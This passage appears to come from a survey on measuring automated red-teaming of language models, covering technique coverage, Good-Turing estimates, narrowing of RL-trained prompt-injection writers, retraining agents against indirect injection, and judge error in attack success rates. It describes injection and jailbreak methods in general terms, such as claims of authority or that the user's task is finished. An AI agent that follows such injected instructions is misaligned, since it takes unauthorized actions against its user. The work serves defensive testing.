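A fair comparison of coverage needs several sample sizes, because the system that shows more techniques in a small sample may show fewer in a large one. Suppose one system draws on 20 techniques and uses five in every text, while another draws on 30 and uses one at a time. If each uses its techniques equally often, eight successful texts from the first system would contain about 18 different techniques, and eight from the second would contain about seven. With a hundred successful texts from each, the counts would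 be about 20 and 29. The ranking also reversed on AgentDojo, where PIMiner led in samples of eight and AutoPI led in samples of 60 or more.

Technique coverage also differs from line coverage because it counts only techniques that succeed, whereas a line counts if a test runs it, even if the program doesn't fail. Technique coverage therefore falls as the tested model gets safer. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI succeeded in only six of 97 scenarios and covered nine techniques, under a stricter labelling rule. Testers should also report which techniques the testing system tried, so that readers can distinguish a robust model from a narrow test.

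The list limits comparisons between families of mutation. It has a single entry for meaningless text, so nearly all the suffixes from a search like GCG would count as one technique, even if they exposed several faults.

### Estimating what remains unseen

A tester who has found 20 techniques may also want to know how likely the next success is to use a new one. The Good-Turing method estimates this probability from the number of techniques that have appeared exactly once. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces the method to wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, where I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing. Ecologists adopted it to estimate how many animals belong to species they have not yet found. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought it to fuzzing by treating each test input as an animal and each behaviour it triggers as a species.

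If f₁ kinds have appeared exactly once among n observations, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is approximately

U = f₁ / n

If three techniques appear once among 200 successes, the next success has about a 1.5% chance of using a new one. To see why, pick one of the 200 at random and imagine that it came last. It would have been new at that point only if its technique appears nowhere else in the sample, which is true of three of the 200. (If successes combine several techniques, the formula instead estimates the average number of new techniques in the next success.)

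The imagined tester had seen only 199 successes before the last one, so the estimate is on average slightly too high for someone who has seen all 200. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) confirmed this in simulations where the true chance was known. With 25 observations, for example, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance was 27.7%.

A single estimate can be much further off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

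1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/n)

For 200 successes and 95% confidence, the margin of error is about 36 percentage points, so the 1.5% estimate guarantees only that the true chance is below about 38%. This is the worst case across all possible distributions, and the usual error should be much smaller. Guaranteeing an error of at most five percentage points would take about 10,300 successes.

Böhme ran American Fuzzy Lop on an image-processing program. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths through the program, 447 of which had each been reached by only one input. The chance that the next input would find a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, or one in 142,000. After another 12 hours, it was about one in 1.3 million.

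The total number of paths was harder to estimate. A formula called Chao1 also uses f₂, the number of kinds seen exactly twice:

estimated total = kinds found + f₁² / (2f₂)

(This version leaves out a factor that is almost exactly 1 in a large sample.) After 12 hours f₂ was 70, so the estimated total was about 6,370 paths. After 24 hours the estimate was about 5,200. The fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week, so the first estimate was probably too high and the second was certainly too low. One likely cause is that the fuzzer keeps changing which inputs it mutates, while the formula assumes that it draws them the same way throughout.

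The program never crashed during the week. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that when no test has failed, the Good-Turing estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next test fails, because a first failure would be a new kind of behaviour. After 12 hours that limit was 7 in a million. If the tests had been independent, the formula for repeated tries would have given a far lower limit, about 5 in 100 million at 95% confidence. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore more useful for judging how much new behaviour remains than for setting an upper limit on the failure rate.

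Böhme stresses that the estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate from its seeds and operators. The same limit applies to prompts. When AutoPI revised one fixed text, it had covered 20 techniques by the 100th attempt per scenario, and 500 more attempts added none. It covered 31 on the same model when it worked through the full list, so a tester who saw only the fixed-text results could have wrongly concluded that little remained to find.

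Labelling mistakes affect this estimate more than they affect an ordinary average, because a wrong label can easily create a technique that appears only once. If two of the three such techniques in the earlier example were mistakes, the estimate would fall from 1.5% to 0.5%.

Researchers have applied the Good-Turing estimate and related methods to several questions about language models:

- *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) estimates the share of possible meanings that a model has not yet expressed in its answers to a question, and adjusts the Good-Turing estimate where it is unreliable.
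- *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) concerns how many theorems language models know.
- *Forking* (2026) estimates how often a familiar passage will continue in a way that the model did not see in training.
- *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to situations that a machine learning system has met too rarely to handle reliably, and notes that few researchers have made this link to deployment risk explicit.

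A related method, capture-recapture, comes closer to measuring the completeness of a test. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) mentions its use in estimating how complete an LLM security audit is. If two searches find n₁ and n₂ kinds of failure, and m kinds appear in both lists, the estimated total is

n₁n₂ / m

AutoPI's results allow a rough check of this formula. With the full list, AutoPI covered 31 techniques. The three systems it was compared with covered 28 between them, and AutoPI also covered 25 of those. The formula gives 31 × 28 / 25, or about 34.7, and the list contains 34.

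Such a close match may be luck, because the formula assumes that finding a technique in one search makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. Two searches that both find the easy failures will overlap too much, which makes the estimated total too low. The labellers could choose only from the 34 techniques on the list, so the calculation also can't show whether the list is missing any.

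## Do guided searches keep finding the same failure?

When the reward depends only on success, reinforcement learning tends to repeat the same kind of attack. For example, nearly all of CtH's successful injections contained claims of authority. As a result, the tester collects many copies of one failure, and a developer who retrains the model on them may fix little else.

### Why a reward for success narrows a search

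Many recent prompt writers learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The writer produces a group of prompts for the same request, and training gives each prompt an advantage:

A = (r − r̄) / σ

Here r is 1 if the prompt succeeded and 0 if it failed, r̄ is the group's average reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If four of 16 prompts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. The successes get the same advantage whether they use four different tricks or all use the same one.

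A small difference in success rate can then become a large difference in how often each trick is used. Suppose the writer can use two tricks to make the cooking assistant explain puncture repair. A story about catering a bike race works on 50% of tries, and slang works on 40%. The writer starts by using each half the time. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies each trick's share by its success rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. After ten rounds the story makes up 90% of the prompts, and after 20 rounds 99%. Slang still works on 40% of tries, but the tester hardly ever sees it.

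### Rewards for varied wording

One remedy is to reward variety as well. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) added rewards based on Self-BLEU and embedding similarity, and both increased the measured variety of the prompts. But a prompt-writing model can also earn such rewards through trivial edits. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this with RL-Hammer, a tool that learns to write prompt injections. It changed capitalization and wording, or put irrelevant text at the start, but kept using the same trick.

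The problem also occurs in harmless tasks. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model rewarded for variety and for correct answers to maths problems. It learned to answer correctly and then add random text. Reducing the variety reward for text unrelated to the question did not solve this, because the model switched to superficially related text.

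In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried methods that keep a writer's choice of tokens from becoming too predictable. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune. Another kept the tokens varied but left the main strategy unchanged. The researchers concluded that the reward probably needs to measure differences in strategy.

A variety reward can also disrupt training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), adding this reward slightly lowered success on the kinds of task used in training but raised it on other kinds. With different settings, the reward made training collapse.

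### Different wording, same topic

Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RedTopic*, measured variety of topic separately from variety of wording. Their score for one successful prompt is

D = 1 − the average of cos(t, tⱼ) over its k nearest neighbours

Here t is the embedding of a prompt and its reply, and each tⱼ is the embedding of another successful prompt and its reply. The embeddings come from a version of Llama Guard, which is trained to distinguish kinds of harm.

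The team checked the measure on prompts with known topics. Sets that used one template for many topics scored 10.9 to 15.2 on a scale where 100 means unrelated, while sets that used many templates for one topic scored 2.6 to 5.3. An ordinary sentence embedding tended to give the one-topic sets higher scores instead. Another safety classifier, DuoGuard, did not clearly separate the two kinds of set, so the results depend on the choice of classifier.

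The table shows five methods tested on GPT-4o, with both kinds of variety multiplied by 100.

| Method | Success rate | Variety of wording | Variety of topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT (rewards success only) | 37.7% | 14.6 | 2.1 |
| CRT (adds rewards for varied wording) | 82.4% | 19.0 | 1.0 |
| CALM (adds a reward for unfamiliar tokens) | 82.7% | 20.9 | 1.1 |
| ASTRAL (starts from a list of topics) | 6.6% | 0.0 | 13.7 |
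| RedTopic (adds a reward for varied topics) | 23.6% | 21.9 | 13.9 |

RFT's prompts were mostly about hackers and CALM's mostly about assassins. CALM's wording was almost as varied as RedTopic's, so a tester who measured only wording would have missed the repeated topic. Across seven target models, methods with higher success rates tended to produce less varied topics, but variety of wording had no clear link with success.

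These methods differ in many ways, so changing one part of a single method gives stronger evidence. When Ding and colleagues added a topic reward to CALM, its topic score rose from 1.1 to 3.6 and its success rate fell from 82.7% to 51.8%. RedTopic also has a reward for keeping replies close to an everyday starting text. Removing that reward raised the success rate to 61.8% but cut the topic score to 2.8.

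RedTopic had the highest combined score, which is roughly the success rate multiplied by the topic score. It averaged 3.2 on GPT-4o, compared with 2.1 for ASTRAL and 0.9 for CALM. Ding and colleagues interpret this as the number of distinct weaknesses found in 100 tries, but the score measures distance and does not count weaknesses. RedTopic also trained on the topic measure that the score uses. A separate check gave RedTopic some support, because its successes were spread more evenly across standard categories of harm than those of the other methods that work without a list of topics.

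### Variety over the course of training

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* followed three training runs to see when variety falls. The prompt writer, Qwen2.5-14B, earned a reward only for success. The target, Phi-4-mini, trained at the same time to refuse the prompts that had worked. After each of the writer's 24 updates, the experiment collected eight new prompts for each of 26 harmful requests and calculated attack diversity retention (ADR):

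ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

Here d_b(u) is the mean embedding distance between the prompts for request b after u updates, and d_b(0) is the same distance before training. Both sums include only requests with enough valid prompts at both times. In the first run the average distance fell from 0.221 to 0.143, so the writer kept about 64% of its original variety.

The table shows a final check with newly written prompts. First-try success is the share of requests for which the first prompt worked on the untrained target.

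| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final ADR | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Final ADR, prompts of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-try success before training | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| First-try success after training | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Gain in first-try success | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Variety rose before it fell. In the first run, ADR reached 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In the second, it reached 1.66 after two. A tester who measured variety only early in training could have concluded that training increased it.

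The decision to stop depended on the data as well as the budget. It came just after the confidence intervals of all three runs had fallen below 0.75, the threshold for counting a run as narrowed. No run had met this criterion in the two earlier rounds of checks. Stopping at a low point can exaggerate a fall, and the first run had already dropped to 0.66 once and recovered to 0.83 two updates later.

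Prompt length accounts for part of the fall in variety. Among prompts of similar length, the upper bounds of the confidence intervals were between 0.75 and 1 in all three runs, so some loss of variety remained.

In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tested whether the attacker uses fewer kinds of attack because the target keeps learning to refuse the others. Tava repeated the training once with a target that never changed and once with an attacker that learned at half speed.

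| Training | ADR after 12 updates | ADR after 24 updates | Prompts that succeeded after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer and target both learn | 0.89 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Target never changes | 0.50 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Both learn, writer at half speed | 1.00 | 0.71 | 53% |

The writer's prompts became less varied even when the target never changed, so a changing target cannot be the only cause. The prompts stayed more varied when the writer learned more slowly, but it succeeded less often.

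By the end of the run in which both models learned at normal speed, 83% to 88% of the training prompts began with the same four words. In the last six updates, prompts with this opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%, so rarer openings still worked fairly often, like slang in the earlier example. A measure based on shared three-word sequences hardly changed, because even prompts with the same opening had few such sequences in common.

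Tava ran each condition only once. The first two conditions had identical settings until after the second update, yet their ADR already differed by 0.16 by then. A single classifier judged every reply, so the common opening may have worked partly because that classifier favoured the replies the opening produced. The experiment did not vary the reward, though doing so would be the most direct test of whether the reward causes the narrowing.

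### Does a larger set of failures make a better repair?

Repetition matters more to a developer who wants to retrain a model on its failures than to a tester who only wants to show that the model can fail. He and colleagues tested this with RL-Hammer and a similar tool, PISmith. In 560 practice tasks, each tool used indirect injections to try to make an AI agent carry out an unauthorized action. The team kept every successful injection and retrained the agent on each tool's set.

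On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were much closer, at 27.32% for PISmith and 25.18% for RL-Hammer.

The team retrained each model in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to act on data containing an injection as it had acted on clean data. Reinforcement learning let it choose its own actions and rewarded it only if it completed the user's task without obeying the injection. The team then tested each retrained agent against three new attacks on 40 AgentDojo tasks not used in training. One attack used fixed text, and the other two revised their injections over around 250 attempts per task.

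The table shows the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the agent. The last column is for PIPETTE's own search tool, described below.

| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's set | PISmith's set | PIPETTE's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
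| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

In the first row, PISmith's larger set left the agent open to hijacking on 47.5% of the tasks, compared with 27.5% for RL-Hammer's. PISmith's set also gave the worse result in two of the other three rows.

This is limited evidence that the larger set was worse. The main result is 19 tasks against 11 (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). If the two agents were equally vulnerable and the results were independent, chance would produce a gap of at least eight tasks about one time in ten. The other gaps are one or two tasks. If each row were a coin toss, PISmith's set would do worse in at least three of the four rows 31% of the time.

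The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend. The team chose them because fixed attacks had already succeeded on them against the original Qwen3-4B, so the percentages do not estimate how often attacks would succeed on AgentDojo as a whole.

Some of the gap may come from agents giving up more easily. In the first row, the agent trained on RL-Hammer's set completed 54.6% of ordinary tasks with no injection, compared with 60.8% for the one trained on PISmith's. An agent that stops early has fewer chances to obey an injection. This doesn't explain the Llama result with reinforcement learning, where the agent trained on RL-Hammer's set completed more ordinary tasks and also resisted more attacks.

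The retraining method mattered more than the choice between the two tools. Supervised fine-tuning with PISmith's set reduced the number of hijacked Qwen tasks from 19 to 5, but it also lowered the completion rate on ordinary tasks to 53.6%.

Even so, the experiment shows that a tool's success rate is a poor guide to how useful the failures it finds are for retraining. PISmith broke about 385 of the Qwen tasks and RL-Hammer about 187, but retraining on PISmith's failures did not produce a clearly safer agent.

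Two other studies offer evidence on whether a lack of variety was the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that training against a larger, more capable prompt writer reduced harmful replies on the WildJailbreak benchmark from 31.7% to 21.2%, although the model also answered fewer harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. On the DAN benchmark the rate fell only from 25.7% to 24.0%, and they suggest that a narrow range of training prompts may explain the model's weakness there. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 on RedTopic's prompts and found that it refused harmful requests 25% more often, on average, than a version trained on prompts from a method that rewards only varied wording. GPT-2 is far less capable than current models, so this result may not apply to them.

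### Rewarding new techniques

To test whether the tools had repeated themselves, He and colleagues compared the techniques in their injections. A language model described how each successful injection diverted the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. One technique, for example, is to claim that the user's task is already finished. The team computed an embedding, x, of each description, and a method called sparse dictionary learning searched for 32 basic patterns such that

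x ≈ γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + … + γ₃₂d₃₂

Each d is a pattern and the matching γ is its weight. The method favours solutions with mostly zero weights, so each description combines only a few patterns. This suits injections because one text can use several techniques.

A language model rates how fully the closest patterns explain a new injection, giving an explainability score, E, from 0 to 1. At regular intervals, the team built patterns from each tool's successes and tried to use them to explain injections from the fixed-text attack, ChatInject. If a tool kept finding relevant techniques, E should have risen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's score stagnated or drifted downward after the first two intervals.

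PIPETTE's search tool uses the same score as part of its reward:

technique reward = s × (1 − E)

Here s is 1 if the injection succeeds and 0 if it fails. A successful injection with a familiar technique might have an E of 0.9 and receive a reward of 0.1, while one with a new technique might have an E of 0.2 and receive 0.8. A failed injection receives 0, so the writer can't get this reward for strange text that doesn't work. The writer also gets the ordinary reward for success, which has twice the weight.

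PIPETTE rebuilds its list of patterns every 25 training steps. If the list were fixed, the writer could find one new technique and earn the full reward for repeating it. PIPETTE also keeps the old patterns, so the writer gains little by returning to an earlier technique.

This tool's explainability score reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. Its set of injections gave the best result in every row of the table above, but variety may not be the only reason. The tool also broke the most tasks, 70.54% on Qwen3-4B, and collected the most injections, 8,299. It worked on 12 tasks per training step, compared with four for the other tools, so over 250 steps it could try each of the 560 tasks an average of about 5.4 times instead of 1.8. A fairer test would retrain the agent on samples of equal size that cover the same tasks and differ only in technique. The score is also uncertain because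 the team has not compared the language model's ratings with human ones.

### Keeping the retrained agent useful

PIPETTE retrains the agent to check, before it acts, whether the latest data contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user's request. The aim is to protect the agent without making it refuse every suspicious task.

A second part of the training assigns credit to individual tokens. It compares the probability of each token under two instructions, one to ignore the injection (p⁺) and one to follow it (p⁻):

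token reward = ln(p⁺ / p⁻)

If a token has a probability of 0.6 under the first instruction and 0.2 under the second, its reward is about 1.1, and training makes that token more likely. The full method also subtracts an average and limits extreme values. Per-token rewards show which part of an agent's long series of actions went wrong, which a single pass or fail cannot do.

Retraining Qwen3-4B on PIPETTE's set with only the pass-or-fail reward cut ChatInject's success rate from 46.2% to 3.6%. Adding the checks and the token reward lowered it to 1.4%. These additions had a larger effect on usefulness, raising the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 58 to 63 out of 97. It had completed 60 before any retraining.

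He and colleagues also tried the complete method on larger models. The table shows how many of the 40 hard tasks were broken by the stronger of the two adaptive attacks. The existing defences are Meta-SecAlign for Llama and SecOPD for Qwen.

| Model | No added defence | Existing defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 | not tested | 4 |

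These results apply to the whole method, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from varied injections. The attacks also used a small, four-billion-parameter model to write the injections, and its instructions were not tailored to PIPETTE. A stronger attacker or more attempts might break more tasks. PIPETTE searches the model only before retraining it, so it cannot find weaknesses that retraining creates.

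## When can two success rates be compared?

One test tool may have a higher attack success rate than another because it is better at finding failures, because it had more tries, or because the judge made more mistakes on the replies it elicited. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two conditions that must hold before such a comparison can show which tool is better or which model is safer.

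One condition, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one would fail this condition, however many patients took part. The other condition, measurement validity, is that each rate must accurately measure its quantity. In a prompt test, the seed prompts must be requests the model should refuse, and the judge must label the replies correctly.

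Readers can check these conditions only if they know what the tester meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend stating what counts as a success, which population of requests the seeds represent, and what the tester may do, including the number of tries. For the cooking assistant, the tester could estimate the share of customers' off-topic questions for which the assistant answers at least one of ten random mutants.

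### The best of 392 replies against one

Their main example is a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which introduced Generation Exploitation, a method that varies the temperature and similar settings. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the paper reported a success rate of 0.89 for this method and 0.31 for GCG.

The two methods made very different numbers of attempts at each request. Generation Exploitation drew eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG ran for 500 steps, and the judge assessed one reply to the final suffix. A request with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392, so the gap in success rates doesn't show which method is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the suffixes that GCG produced along the way, which would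 make the comparison closer.

They then repeated the experiment with 49 replies per request under every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed but gave others a small chance instead of none, and repeated tries turned many of those small chances into successes.

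Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without using any attack method. They sent each unaltered request 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The requests came from Junjie Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 attack methods, in which the best method reached a success rate of 88% on the same model with about 50 tries. Most of the others scored below 60%.

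It is unclear whether the best method beat plain repetition, because the two studies used different judges and the 83%, based on 160 requests, has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so neither figure applies to current models, but the check is just as useful on them.

Even when two models get the same number of tries, which one looks safer may depend on that number. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several small models. When each model gave its most probable reply, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both failed on 1.6% of requests. With sampled replies, Llama failed on fewer requests than Qwen up to about 1,000 replies per request, but on more after that. After 10,000 replies per request, the failure rates were 74.0% for Llama and 63.9% for Qwen. A single classifier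 judged the replies, so some of these failures may be false alarms.

### Three rates from the same replies

Studies also combine their results in different ways. Suppose a tester tries three wordings of four off-topic questions on the cooking assistant:

| Wording | Punctures | Tax | Chess | Laundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | answers | answers | declines | declines |
| Slang | declines | answers | answers | declines |
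| Role play | declines | declines | declines | answers |

The assistant answers five of the 12 prompts, so the tester could report a success rate of 42%. The tester could also report 50%, the success rate of the best single wording, or 100%, because the assistant answers each question in at least one wording. *GPTFUZZER* uses "Top-1" for the success rate of the best single wording, while Chu and colleagues use it for the share of requests on which any attempt succeeds.

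The 50% rate probably overestimates how often the wording would succeed on new questions, because the tester chose the best wording after seeing the results. Testing it on questions not used to choose it would give a fairer estimate.

### Seeds that the model may answer

Complying with some of Chu and colleagues' 160 requests would not break the rules they were meant to test. One such request is "How do adult content creators manage their online presence?" Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's usage policy. They found that complying would clearly break the policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be allowed in two.

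A high success rate on such requests may mean only that the model answers reasonable questions. The 83% from plain repetition has the same weakness, since it was measured on the same requests. Success rates are also hard to compare between topics. If the political requests are milder than the ones about crime, a model will comply with more of them even if it is equally careful about both.

### How judge errors change the result

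Let a be the true success rate. The judge correctly flags a share TPR of the successes (its true positive rate) and wrongly flags a share FPR of the other replies (its false positive rate). Successes make up a share a of all replies, so correct flags make up TPR × a. The remaining share is 1 − a, so false flags make up FPR × (1 − a). The expected reported rate is the sum:

expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

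Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally safe, with a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The reported rates still differ:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's true positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's false positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
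| Expected reported rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System B looks less safe only because the judge flags its replies more readily. Something similar may have happened in a study by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a language model judge reversed the order, giving 64% and 36%.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for a, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

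a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5. The tester has to estimate the error rates separately for each system, from replies that people have labelled. Using one set of labels for both systems saves work but can make the comparison less accurate. In this example, the average error rates are 0.83 and 0.23. Using them for both systems gives 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B, which widens the false gap from 0.14 to 0.23.

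Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can reverse a comparison in practice. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro exam, a shared correction ranked two models in the wrong order with high apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting J = TPR − FPR separately for each model. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error. A difference in J between models is a warning against sharing labels, but sharing can be unsafe even when the values are equal, as in the example above, where J is 0.60 for both systems.

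The formula applies to single replies. With 50 tries per request, the judge has more chances to mistake a failed attempt for a success, so some of the 83% from repeated sampling may be judge error. This is a particular concern at a temperature of 2.0, where replies can be incoherent.

### How often do judges agree with people?

Recent studies differ widely on how often automated judges agree with people. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two human experts agreed with each other on 93.4% of 700 replies, so there may be little room for improvement on data like this.

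In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by contrast, four judges were on average only slightly better than guessing. People labelled 6,642 replies from four open models under several attacks, including GCG and Best-of-N. One of the judges, the HarmBench classifier, had agreed with people on 88.3% of the first set in Mu's comparison. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, its accuracy on replies to unaltered requests ranged from 45% to 58%, depending on the model.

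The choice of replies probably explains part of this difference. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge would label correctly. The result therefore describes difficult cases and not all the replies in a test. Those cases still matter, because they make up the reported success rate. People found only 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful. (The paper gives this as 78%, but it is 22%.)

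In one of the same study's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after it. The correction multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. This makes sense if the tester stops at the first flagged reply, but it lowers the rate too much if the tester collects several, because only one has to be a real success. The study therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies per request. Adding more judges helped less, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

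Judges can also miss successes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used 596 labelled replies to test a classifier trained for the task and three general chat models. The classifier found 97.4% of the successes, while the chat models found between 6% and 65%. On these replies, the success rate measured with the classifier would be about 1.17 times the true rate, and the rate measured with the least sensitive chat model would be less than a tenth of the true rate.

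The judge in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) missed 23.6% of the successes that people identified. It missed 33% in biology but only 11.4% in cyber security. If an attack succeeded on half of the requests in each area, this judge would find successes on about 34% in biology and 44% in cyber security, so the attack would wrongly appear to work better in cyber security.

When real failures are rare, most flags can be false. For LEST, people confirmed only 19 of 312 flags. This can happen even with a good judge. On Mu's second set, the reported scores imply that JADES found 67 of the 73 successes and wrongly flagged 10 of the other 257 replies. With the same error rates, a model that fails on 1% of requests would appear to fail on 4.8%, and about four in five flags would be false.

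### What does a success rate say about ordinary use?

Even a correctly measured success rate applies to prompts that a tester chose or searched for because they might cause failures. The chance of a failure in ordinary use also depends on how often people write such prompts. To estimate that chance, a tester has to specify an input distribution, which gives each possible prompt a probability.

If failures are rare, drawing prompts at random from this distribution will seldom find one. Importance sampling instead draws from a second distribution in which failures are more common, then corrects for the difference. If p(x) is the probability of prompt x in ordinary use, q(x) is its probability in the test, and F(x) is 1 if it causes a failure and 0 otherwise, then

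failure probability = average of F(x) × p(x)/q(x), over prompts drawn from q

Suppose one customer question in 10,000 mentions a bike race, and the cooking assistant wrongly answers half of those questions and no others. The true failure rate is 0.00005. A tester who draws 1,000 questions at random has a 95% chance of seeing no failures. If the tester instead chooses 500 of the 1,000 questions to mention a bike race, about 250 will cause failures. Such questions are 5,000 times as common in the test as in ordinary use, so the tester counts each failure as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 250 / 5,000 / 1,000, or 0.00005, which matches the true rate.

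In practice, the tester doesn't know which prompts to make more common. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used gradients to find them. They estimated the probability that a random prompt would make a particular token the model's top choice for the next token. Their simpler method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), changes the probability of each token at each position:

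q(token) ∝ p(token) × exp(g/T)

Here g is the average gradient of the target token's score with respect to the token in the prompt, and T controls the size of the change. With g = 2 and T = 1, a token becomes about 7.4 times as common relative to one with g = 0. The method draws prompts from q, updates the gradients and repeats.

ITGIS treats each position separately, so it can miss tokens that matter only in combination. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) adapts GCG to handle these combinations. At each step, it picks a position at random and uses the gradient to propose a new token. Because MHIS needs a representative collection of prompts that work well, rather than the single one GCG searches for, it then accepts or rejects the proposal by a rule that makes the search visit each prompt in proportion to q.

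Wu and Hilton tested both methods on very small language models, with eight kinds of random text as input. The target tokens had true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured with about 4.3 billion random prompts per model and input type. They limited each method to roughly 65,000 model calls. The table shows the average error, where 0 is perfect, an estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7.

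| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The first row represents ordinary random sampling, which would almost never find the target with this budget. QLD splits the model's activations into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts as if the two were independent, instead of searching for prompts. MHIS performed best on the two larger models, perhaps because combinations of tokens matter more in them.

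These errors are still large, and they would be larger in practice. Many of the estimates were zero, for which the error score is undefined, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester would not know. The experiments also covered only single-token outputs at temperature 0, and prompts whose tokens were independent of one another, unlike the tokens in real questions.

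Wu and Hilton point out that any method for finding failures can also be used to estimate how often they occur, if the tester can calculate p(x)/q(x), the probability of an input in ordinary use divided by its probability under the search method. An attack can therefore succeed often even when the risk in ordinary use is tiny, because this ratio can be very small. If customers' typing errors were random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the chance of typing a particular 20-token suffix would be about 10⁻⁹⁰. Finding that suffix shows that the model can fail, but adds almost nothing to the estimated rate of accidental failures. Attackers don't choose text at random, so that estimate is of little use for judging the risk of deliberate misuse.

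### Later estimates of rare failures

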